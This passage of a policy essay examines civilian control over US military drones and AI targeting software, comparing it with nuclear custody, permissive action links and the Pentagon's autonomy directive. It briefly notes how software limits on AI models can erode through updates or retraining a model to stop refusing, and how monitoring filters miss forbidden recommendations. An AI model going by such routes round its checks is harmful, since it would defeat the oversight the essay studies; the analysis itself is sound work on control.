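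DeVore's argument explains well why the Navy chose a tanker drone. The Air Force could lose the Predator to the Army, but no other service can take over a carrier's deck, so naval aviators were free to turn a drone that might have competed with them into one that supports them. The Navy also had sound reasons to want a tanker, since its fighters were using up many of their flights refueling one another and a stealthy bomber would have cost much more. Fear of losing control over an armed machine seems to have played little part in the decision, so the Navy's slowness is weak evidence that a service without rivals is careful.

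Like the Navy, other services turned down advanced aircraft. Grant's dissertation begins with the puzzle of why the services mostly bought simple drones instead of the most capable ones, even though they had money, mature technology and a need. Competition helps explain why the Air Force took the Predator, but it can't explain why several competing services all declined to adopt the most capable drones.

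### Beliefs, identities and self-steering torpedoes

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald offer an explanation in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), a history of US uncrewed weapons from naval mines to the Reaper. They argue that the Pentagon buys some technologies and neglects others mainly because of service identity, meaning each service's idea of what it is for and how it should fight. A service accepts a drone that helps it do what it already values. The Air Force, for instance, has worked on AI-flown fighters, which do much the same job as its crewed ones.

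Where identity gives no clear guidance, two beliefs have mattered most. One is that the right technology can transform war in a sudden leap. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon research office for decades, spread this idea by teaching and encouraging young officers and officials who later rose to high positions. The other is that Americans will not support a war that kills many of their own troops, a lesson officers drew in Vietnam. Macdonald said at the Hoover event that beliefs from personal experience lasted better than beliefs people had to be taught.

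The second belief can guide purchases even if it is not quite true. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the event, Schneider said research had led her to doubt the simple version of it, because Americans mainly object to casualties when they expect to lose or do not believe in the cause.

Reviewers admired the research more than the causal argument. Hutto, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for an Air Force journal, found its account of causes ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald give much of the credit to "champions" who promote a technology, but in Hutto's reading their narrative often shows those champions succeeding or failing depending on which war came along. Rhodes, in another review, wanted more about demand from the battlefield. Commanders needed an aircraft that could stay over a target far longer than a crewed one, and the Predator could do that, though it was not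 the most advanced drone available. The book also gives little space to the CIA, which pushed the Predator forward.

Identity is also hard to test as an explanation, because it can explain both why pilots resisted drones and why they acquired them. Schneider and Macdonald say the Air Force adopted drones partly because it was insecure about its place as an independent service. A theory that fits both outcomes is hard to disprove unless it predicts which one to expect. Schneider made one such prediction in 2025, when she expected the Marines to lead in adopting cheap drones in large numbers because their identity depends less on any particular machine, though their money comes through the Navy.

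The book's wide definition of an uncrewed weapon helps in thinking about oversight. Schneider complained that people imagine only "tank with man, tank without man", when the Pentagon's real choices include missiles and mines. If identity matters as much as she and Macdonald think, officers will defend human control most stubbornly where a machine would take over a job they are proud of. Self-steering torpedoes threatened nobody's career, so autonomy may enter armed forces most easily inside munitions and software, where no group of officers has a reason to object.

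### Two disappointments without a rival

In 2013 the Army, short of money, decided to retire its Kiowa scout helicopters. It gave their work to Apache attack helicopters paired with Shadow drones, whose video the Apache crews could watch in the cockpit. The Shadow needed a catapult to launch and a cleared strip to land, so it could not easily keep up with helicopters that fly from almost any field.

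Even so, the Army kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler blames the Army's culture, but the lack of a rival may have mattered too. No other service wanted the job of scouting for Army helicopters, so none had a reason to tell Congress that the pairing was failing.

Replicator came from the Pentagon's leadership. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had hundreds.

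The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the chosen models were unreliable, that others were too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and that officials had trouble finding software to control many different models at once. Defense One (2026) described the approach as ad hoc and "hardware-first", and said the joint force still has no established doctrine for swarms. Replicator had bought the drones before anyone had settled how to command them together. The services also had to keep the drones running after the two years ended, which gave them little reason to be enthusiastic about models that others had chosen.

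The services, if anything, cared too little about Replicator, and fighting between them did not cause it to fail. Hicks had the authority to start the program but could not quickly create the factories, software or trained units it needed. Another Secretary might have met the same limits even with a larger budget.

### From a small office to a four-star command

The Pentagon has responded by centralizing more of the work. Replicator's work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which sits inside Special Operations Command because that command can buy quickly and works with all the services. In *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, a statement to the Senate, Major General Steven Marks (2026) said the group's purpose is to "prove out a new way of warfare". According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, the group previously received about $226 million, and the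 Pentagon requested about $54 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much.

Other people had begun to organize drones too. In April, Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced an autonomous warfare command of its own. Its commander wants to use drones against drug cartels and to work with allies, as he explained in Donovan and Evans (2026), *What Does SOUTHCOM's New Autonomous Warfare Command Herald?*

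In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and voted to let the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotics, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Air & Space Forces Association, which lobbies for airmen, objected that a new command "would greatly complicate the development, acquisition and operational use" of drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*. A congressional staffer told the magazine that Pentagon officials had long argued about whether to centralize a young technology and later hand it back to the services, or to give it a permanent command.

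Before Congress acted, Hegseth put most drone programs, including swarming software, under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary. He did so in a June 29 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). A few large programs stayed outside the manager's control, including the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and the Air Force's planned drone companions for its fighters. On September 30, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command.

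Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quoted his aim to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that the people who fight with drones would also help decide what to buy. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology companies, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth. Their November memo, Vincent reported, set three deadlines on the way to the October 2027 target:

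- December 4, 2026: tell the services what career fields to create for robotics
- December 31: confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a service
- January 7, 2027: send the President a nominee for commander

The command's funding is less certain than its dates. The Pentagon expects to start the command with money from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, but Myers (2026) noted in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the bill's passage is in doubt. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group depends on the same kind of bill for nearly all its requested funding increase. If Congress passes neither the funding nor a law, the powers Hegseth can delegate would support only a much smaller command than he described.

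The new career fields may matter more than the headquarters. Rosen would expect them to decide which officers eventually run this kind of warfare. In the same speech, Hegseth said he would cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). With fewer senior posts available, ambitious officers will study closely what this command rewards. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" rapidly and to win the "cost exchange" with an enemy, which an officer could do without ever finding a fault in the systems.

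### Lessons from two earlier commands

The United States has twice before created a combatant command with some of a service's powers.

| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress created it in the 1980s, over Pentagon objections | Part of another command from 2010; a full combatant command from 2018 |
| Money | Its own budget and the power to buy special equipment | Small purchases at first; control of much more of the cyber budget from fiscal 2024 |
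| People | The services recruit and promote them; the command oversees specialist training | The services recruit, train and promote them |
| A civilian check | An assistant secretary, whose role Congress strengthened in 2016 | A duty to notify Congress of sensitive operations within 48 hours |

Congress set up Special Operations Command because the services had neglected their commandos, a problem that became plain in the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980. The command corrected that neglect by getting commandos money and equipment that the services would probably have used elsewhere.

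Supervision was slower to develop. Congress had provided for an assistant secretary to oversee the command from the start, but three decades later, in 2016, legislators still thought the position was too weak. In 2020, after several crimes and scandals, the command reviewed its own culture. The reviewers concluded that the command's emphasis on deploying and completing missions had come at the expense of leadership, discipline and accountability, though they did not find a systemic ethics problem. The command deserves credit for publishing this, although journalists and courts-martial had already exposed the worst cases.

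Responsibility for US cyber forces is still divided. Cyber Command directs operations, but each service recruits and trains its cyber teams in its own way, and some teams have arrived short of skilled people. The commander can blame the services, and they can blame one another. Some experts therefore want a separate cyber service. The commander also heads the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence. Supporters say this lets one person decide quickly whether to watch an enemy's network or disrupt it. Critics think it gives one officer too much power, and that the agency and the command each need their own advocate.

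Autonomous Warfare Command could face the second problem as well as the first. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a subordinate command for it. The services will therefore presumably keep supplying people. Cyber Command's 48-hour rule is the more encouraging precedent. Congress attached a specific duty to a new kind of weapon and could do the same here.

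### One person to call, or one person to silence

In the hypothetical drone attack on a bus, a general, a sergeant, some engineers and a company each made part of the mistake. Central ownership could make it clearer who is responsible. Under the June memo, one manager sets safety standards, oversees operational testing, decides when a drone is ready for mass production and can halt its delivery to units. Legislators therefore know whom to summon if something goes wrong. A single office could also keep one record of every unit's software settings and pool testers, who are in short supply.

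The same memo makes it harder for anyone else to raise concerns. The manager who must approve a drone is also responsible for buying it quickly; Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager leads discussions with Congress about these programs, and service and agency heads must coordinate with the manager before taking part. The manager can also classify information, once Hegseth delegates that power, and can contribute to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from elsewhere.

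An Air Force general who learned that an Army drone ignored orders to return would therefore have to talk to the official responsible for that drone before speaking up. "Coordinate" does not mean "obtain permission", so a determined general could still speak, and legislators can ask questions that no official has cleared. But Feaver's model suggests that a small extra burden matters when the general has little to gain from speaking up, and the general has less to gain once the services no longer compete for the money.

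Hegseth's plan suggests one answer to this, that operators who help buy their own equipment may be its harshest critics. That is plausible, since the Apache crews knew about the Shadow's faults long before the planners acted. But operators are less likely to complain about a drone that flies perfectly and sometimes hits the wrong people. Companies will not raise such problems in their place. Hegseth appointed Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose firms sell technology to the Pentagon, to help lead a separate study of future warfare, and neither has an obvious reason to publicize the weaknesses of autonomous weapons.

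Some rivals will survive the reorganization. The service secretaries sit on the manager's advisory board, and Southern Command has its own drones and ideas. The exempt programs keep their separate managers, who will compete for some of the same money.

The record of US drones since the 1990s is better evidence that rivalry between the services speeds adoption than that it restrains it. Fear of losing the mission to another service helped push the Air Force into drones, while the Navy, which had no such fear, adopted them more slowly. The Army's automatic landings and McHale's report are some evidence that rivals can act as a check, but in both cases one service provided a comparison or an independent investigator. Neither is a clear case of one service going to Congress to denounce another's dangerous weapon. If the main benefit of rivalry is that it provides a comparison, a single owner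 could keep much of that benefit by funding two competing designs and letting different people test them.

The exempt programs will allow a comparison, because from 2027 the Pentagon will probably have some autonomous systems under the single owner and others under the services, with the same Congress and Secretary over both. For each serious fault, investigators could record who found it, how long it took to reach someone outside the program, and whether anyone stopped deliveries until engineers had fixed it. They would have to compare similar systems, since faults will show up sooner in a small attack drone than in a tanker. If faults in the single owner's drones came to light as quickly as those in the services' drones, and the manager sometimes halted a popular program, fears about silencing rivals would look exaggerated. If they surfaced later, and mostly through accidents or the press,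 Congress would have good reason to restore the services' independent say. If the service-run programs had cut their tests short to beat one another into the field, that would be the best evidence yet that rivalry speeds autonomy up.

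## Can civilians impose technical limits on the military? Evidence from nuclear weapons

Congress would depend less on officers to report faults if civilians could build limits into the weapons themselves. In Feaver's model of civilians as principals, such limits make disobedience difficult, so civilians need not rely on detecting and punishing it. The best-documented attempt involved nuclear weapons, which US civilians first tried to keep out of the armed forces' hands and later tried to lock. Many of the records are now declassified.

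### Always and never

A government wants a nuclear weapon always to work when someone with authority orders its use, even after a surprise attack, and never to work otherwise, whether because of an accident, a theft or an officer acting without authority. War on the Rocks credits Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma.

Safeguards against unauthorized or accidental use of nuclear weapons can conflict with the need to keep the weapons usable after an enemy attack. Requiring a code from headquarters to fire a missile stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if an enemy has destroyed the headquarters. Giving the crew the code in advance solves that problem but removes the protection against a rogue crew. Keeping armed bombers in the air protects them from surprise attack but makes accidents more likely. In January 1961 a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina.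 As one of its nuclear weapons fell out, lanyards pulled some of the safety devices into the armed position, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*.

In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the United States had asked its nuclear commands "to do the impossible". But some improvements help ensure both that weapons can always be used when ordered and that they are never used without authorization. For example, a radio network that can survive an attack lets headquarters keep the codes and still deliver them in time.

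### How the armed forces gained custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of US atomic bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account, describes how the armed forces spent the next two decades getting them back.

Officers argued that the people who would use a weapon in war had to know how to handle and repair it, and that a commander should not have to share control of it with another agency. The commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the weapons. Truman refused, and said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities".

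The armed forces then gained custody in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman lets the armed forces keep bombs without their nuclear cores, including in Britain and on Guam |
| 1951 | Truman transfers a small number of nuclear weapons, with the Air Force chief of staff as his personal representative |
| Mid-1950s | President Eisenhower places many more in military custody, but the commission keeps those above 600 kilotons |
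| 1957 | Military officers begin to act as the commission's custodians for these large weapons wherever they are deployed |
| 1959 | The armed forces gain custody of all deployed weapons, including the large ones |
| 1967 | The commission gives up its remaining reserve |

By 1957, a military officer guarding a hydrogen bomb could officially serve as the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian check on the armed forces. The commission had never had enough people to do the job alone. At one storage site around 1950, 11 of its employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. As the stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, relying on civilian custodians became steadily less practical.

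This closely resembles the gradual surrender that pessimists expect with AI, but elected presidents approved these transfers, and a civilian headed the Pentagon. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, denied in 1961 that military custody eroded civilian control. He had a point about authority, but the transfers did remove a physical obstacle, because an officer who wanted to use a weapon without orders no longer had to get it from another agency.

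### Permission in advance

Eisenhower also let commanders use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without a new order from him. He began with air defense in the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that obtained the instructions. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for top commanders, which were still in force during the crises of the early 1960s.

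The permission had conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the nuclear bomber and missile force, applies when a nuclear attack on the United States has definitely occurred and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs. Much of the memorandum is still secret. A draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) limited commanders to military targets and to the size and number of weapons they needed, and required them to report to the President immediately. Other documents from the National Security Archive show that presidents accepted nearly automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

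Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to prepare autonomous drones for a lost radio link in much the same way, by setting limits before the mission. In both cases, the general or drone on the spot has to judge whether the conditions apply. Silence from Washington might mean that a bomb had destroyed the city, or only that a cable had failed. A general could at least consult other officers and hesitate. Outsiders could not comment on Eisenhower's conditions because the public saw no documentary proof that they existed until 1998.

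### The inspection of 1960

The United States also placed nuclear weapons with allied units in Europe while officially keeping custody of them. NATO's military headquarters defined custody to mean that anyone without authorization would need to use force to get a weapon, but did not say how much. By 1960 some allied squadrons could keep two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, with American bombs already attached.

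Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to full and current information about such arrangements. In late 1960 a group led by Representative Chet Holifield visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. A later account describes an armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised shooting the bomb instead.

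Holifield told a closed hearing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), that the United States had "just a token custody" of the nuclear weapons. Staff at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The committee doubted that the alert arrangements were legal, since the law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. It also complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress about them.

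The legislators learned all this because they went to see for themselves and took technical advisers with them. They also came home with Agnew's proposed remedy, an electronic lock on each weapon, with Americans keeping the master control.

### How the locks worked, and who resisted them

The device was first called a "prescribed action link" and later a "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive. It blocks a step needed to arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described two early versions in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that opened only for a preset number. On some other weapons, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, and troops would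 keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

Early locks offered limited protection against an expert with time and tools, and Wiesner said they could not fully guarantee that a captured weapon would be useless. Engineers later buried the locks inside the weapons and designed some to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass.

Kennedy had leverage because the armed forces wanted to send more weapons to Europe. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser stopped shipments for allied forces until plans for locks were under way. In April 1962 Kennedy let the shipments resume and ordered urgent work on the locks. On June 6 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by US forces. Wiesner's memo gave August 1964 as the completion date for this option, and the government asked Congress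 for $23.3 million.

The Joint Chiefs thought existing safety was adequate and doubted that any one device could increase both safety and readiness. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, was about to take command of NATO's forces when he testified at the closed hearing in September 1962. He accepted that locks could help where foreigners might reach a weapon, but worried about putting them on weapons that only Americans held. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that had the codes, troops would be left with weapons they couldn't use. He warned that with a device hurried into service, "we can be disarmed, in effect."

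Holifield partly agreed. The committee that had asked for locks thought Kennedy was going too far by putting them on weapons already in American hands, especially aboard ships, and wanted more experience with the locks first. Civilians therefore disagreed among themselves as well as with officers. Some of the legislators who had pushed hardest for locks thought the danger came from allies, while Wiesner also wanted to stop American troops from firing without permission during a crisis.

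Wiesner answered the worry about communications by saying that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, headquarters could even give them to the American officer beside the weapon, which would make it as ready to use and as risky as it had been without a lock. How much control a lock provides thus depends on who has the code. Eisenhower's advance permission raised the same issue, because a commander who was allowed to fire but had no code could not use the weapon.

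The armed forces came to value the locks for making it safer to spread weapons among more bases in a crisis. Installation took much longer than Wiesner had planned. In 1974, when a crisis over Cyprus set two NATO members against each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. Navy weapons at sea largely remained exempt because submarines are hard to reach by radio and foreign troops do not handle their missiles. Kennedy imposed a technical limit that the Joint Chiefs disliked, but it covered only some weapons and took years of work.

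### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later founded a group campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, said that crews of the Minuteman, a US land-based missile, used the launch code 00000000 until 1977. But the Air Force told Congress that this code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

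Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's own manuals. According to a 1973 manual, crews would normally leave the code switches in the underground launch center set to eight zeros. The launch checklist included a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a different code. By March 1978, the checklist included that step. Blair also quoted a declassified official history, which says that new equipment installed under a 1977 program would remove the enabling code from the launch center, so that crews would receive it only with an order to fire.

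This is good evidence for Blair's main point. Before the change, the crew already had everything needed to enable the missile, whatever the Air Force meant by a "code". Two officers were still supposed to work together, so control of the missile did not rest with one person, but Blair described crew members sleeping on duty in violation of that rule.

It is much less clear that the Air Force used zeros to defy a president. Kennedy's June 1962 order on locks covered weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in the United States. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a study before deciding whether to put locks on Minuteman, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

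According to Blair, the change came in 1977 because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It planned to let one officer nap during a shift, and needed a lock to replace the protection that a second officer who was awake was supposed to provide. If he is right, the stronger limit arrived when it also solved a problem for the Air Force. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. The codes stop a launch crew from acting alone, but both organizations are part of the Pentagon, so no separate civilian agency holds the codes.

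### How an AI agent differs from a warhead

Nuclear weapons were more numerous than the comparison with software suggests. In the mid-1950s, one general said the Army alone needed 151,000. But they were easier to track than software because each contained material that only government plants could make and inspectors could count. A military unit can copy a small AI model in minutes and keep using an old version that lacks a new limit. A large model that runs only in the cloud, as OpenAI's does for the Pentagon, is easier to control, but nobody can monitor a model running on a drone once the drone loses contact.

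A coded lock also has a much simpler job. It checks whether someone has entered the right number before one specific act. A targeting agent makes many small judgments about what to show, what to leave out and how to rank the rest. Requiring a code for each one would remove the reason for using the agent, while requiring a code only before a strike would leave its rankings unchecked. A proposed ban on AI-initiated nuclear launch is easier to define than most limits on agents because a launch is still one specific act.

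Software can also check the agent's actions, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly allows one forbidden recommendation for every 10,000 recommendations an agent makes. At 5,000 a day, the rate an official gave for targets processed with Claude, it would let one through every two days on average. That might be tolerable if a person still examined each target properly.

Inspectors can examine a physical lock and expect to find the same one next month. To change Minuteman launch codes, crews have to visit the launch sites, and the process can take up to 20 hours, according to *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A software update, by contrast, can reach thousands of machines overnight. This helps engineers fix dangerous faults quickly, but an update can also weaken a limit without anyone intending it. Someone with a copy of a model can often retrain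 it to stop refusing certain requests. Testers who approved one version may therefore know little about the version in use.

### What civilians could lock

Some of these problems would disappear if engineers locked the weapon instead of the agent. A drone could have a separate circuit that prevents it from firing outside a set area or after a set time, both entered by a commander before launch. The AI model could not change these settings. The lock would need no messages during the flight, which largely answers Lemnitzer's worry about communications. The timer would work even under heavy jamming, but the area limit would be less reliable because an enemy who jams satellite navigation can prevent the drone from determining its location.

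Kennedy's example suggests that civilians should demand such locks before delivery, while the armed forces still want something from them. Congress could refuse to pay for armed drones that lack the lock. It would need its own engineers to judge whether the lock worked, much as Holifield's group had Agnew. The Minuteman case suggests that officers would accept a lock more readily if it also helped them, for instance by keeping a lost drone from attacking their own troops.

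A lock of this kind cannot prevent an authorized attack that is a mistake. The officers who struck the school at Minab had permission to attack that site, so a coded lock would not have stopped them. Likewise, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and permissive action links help enforce that decision whether or not it is wise. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* adds that presidents may defer to military experts even on nuclear decisions, which makes civilian control weaker in practice than under the formal rules.

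The politics have also changed since 1962, when a civilian president imposed limits on reluctant generals. In 2026 the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted Anthropic's limits removed. A Secretary of Defense who controls a technical limit can remove it. For such limits to hold, Congress would have to require them by law and make sure that somebody outside the Secretary's office checked them.

### A test with drones in use

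Congress could test whether such limits last by requiring the firing lock on one type of armed drone and sending inspectors to units a year later. The inspectors should pick drones at random and read their settings, since a policy document would not have revealed the zeros on the Minuteman panels. A commander who set the permitted area to an entire theater of war and the time limit to a year would comply with the rule but make the lock almost useless.

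The inspectors would also need to know how often the lock had blocked a lawful attack, whether it still worked after each software update, and whether anyone had changed the settings without leaving a record. Engineers who had not built the lock should try to get around it with the tools an ordinary unit has.

The most useful results would come from units that were under pressure and had missed real targets because of the lock. If those units had still kept the lock's limits narrow, and the engineers could not easily bypass it, civilians would have good evidence that they can build control into autonomous weapons against the military's wishes. If units had routinely widened the limits or disabled the lock, and their superiors had let them, the lock would be little better than a written rule. Locks might also last on large drones but not on cheap ones that soldiers modify themselves. Congress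 could then require locks where they work and rely on testing and training elsewhere.

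## Do rules, testing and legislatures keep pace? The United States since 2012

No US law requires a firing lock on armed drones, so for now control depends mainly on written rules and testing. Those rules constrain a service only if it submits its weapons for review, waits for the answer and accepts a refusal. Optimists expect services to mostly do this, while pessimists expect them to field weapons first and get waivers afterward.

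The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It established the US standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. It does not ban any weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon have thought it did, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. It sets out when a highly autonomous weapon needs a formal review beyond those that every weapon goes through.

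### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Some requirements apply to all weapons with autonomous functions. Testers must try them in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and again after significant software changes. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Lawyers must review it. People must also be able to step in if it starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

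The extra review requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. None of these officials works for a single service, so a service can't approve its own weapon alone. The 2023 revision created a working group to help with these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

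Many weapons are exempt from the extra review.

| System | Extra review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot chooses each target | No | A person selects the target |
| Drone that loses its link and continues to a target the pilot had chosen | No | A person selected the target earlier |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles while a crew watches | No | Exemption for supervised defense against very fast or very large attacks |
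| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from incoming weapons | No | Exemption added in 2023 |
| Jammer that finds and disrupts radars by itself | No | It applies no lethal or physical force |
| Drone that circles over a desert and attacks any radar it detects | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Software that proposes targets to a commander | No | The commander formally selects the target |

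The exemption for supervised defense is reasonable, but it also covers systems like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Army's ordinary tests had revealed Patriot's fault before the war, so another review would have helped only if somebody had acted on its findings.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Since June 2026, the manager responsible for quickly buying most drones has reported to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary can therefore be under pressure to deliver a drone while also having the power to waive its senior review.

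The directive "does not cover" science and technology work, according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision and was quoted by Breaking Defense. Laboratories need that freedom, but the directive's two approvals suit a weapon that moves from laboratory to formal development to the field over several years. A staff officer who builds an agent in a week may never start anything that looks like formal development.

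It is hard to tell how much the extra review has restrained anyone, because the Pentagon publishes no list of the weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders can't say whether officials have ever refused one. The defense act Congress passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The next year's act requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

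The directive changed slowly. Horowitz called the 2023 version "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He said it was issued then because the Pentagon requires officials to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. In the decade between the two versions, AI went from struggling to recognize cats in photographs to writing essays.

### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

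President Trump ordered a much faster schedule on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.

The order gives the Pentagon little detail about what to change. The new directive must respect the chain of command and fit four general aims. Adoption and adaptation are about speed, so agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. Assurance requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and under accountability, commanders remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law. Controllability here means being able to monitor what a system does and correct it, which is most of what oversight requires. But the memorandum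 does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central standard of the current directive.

Under the assurance aim, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without government approval. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over this issue. The memorandum also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. Both steps increase the government's control over suppliers but add no limits on how it uses their software.

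Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from the key steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had separately declared, in the defense act of 2024, that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out such decisions, but a declaration of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

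A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026).

By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have issued one internally, in which case the defense committees should have heard about it. The public cannot yet know whether the senior reviews, the exemptions or the human-judgment standard will change. The delay is not necessarily a bad sign, since Gallego was worried about haste and 90 days is very little time to rewrite a policy that affects every service.

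Yearly reviews could help oversight by letting officials respond when, for example, agents begin to assign targets to one another. But they could also harm it by giving officials regular chances to drop requirements they find inconvenient, and fewer people will read the fifth revision closely than the first.

### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS analysis that software can meet that definition. When a program decides which drone attacks which vehicle and sends the order, the drone only carries out the program's decision. Yet officials still apply the definition mainly to physical systems such as drones and munitions. Bondar and Mande want it to cover every agent that can choose and attack targets by itself, including one that only directs other weapons.

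They point out that the June memorandum supports this reading, because it treats AI as layers of technology and requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable. They want the military to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now rather than slow down, and to examine after each mission how the software behaved and where it failed.

Tan agrees that there is a gap, since "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, but thinks the Pentagon can close it by updating its existing definitions. The two positions overlap, because Bondar and Mande keep the directive's test of who selects and engages the target. In practice, they disagree about how many systems the officials would have to review.

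Bondar and Mande's proposal leaves unclear which agents the directive would cover. Their formal definition covers only software that can complete an attack without an operator. That would exclude the Pentagon's Agent Network, which offers targeting options and leaves the decision to a commander. But they also write that, under their proposal, the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That wording would include Agent Network and, arguably, a program that summarizes intelligence reports for the people who choose targets.

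The wider version would cover the software that mattered in the war with Iran. Reviewers of Maven might have asked what staff believed it was checking, since some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to catch old data that it missed. The disadvantage is the number of reviews. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. If a quarter of these could contribute to a strike, the senior officials would have to do about 190 reviews, two for each system. They would probably either fall behind or start approving systems without reading the files, much like a headquarters that receives too many targets.

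A middle course would keep the senior review for software that can order an attack by itself and require a lighter, independent test for software that ranks or recommends targets. Testers would check how often that software misses errors and whether its users know its limits. Agent Network would then get some formal scrutiny, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would not have to review every summarizing tool.

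### The Senate committee's rules

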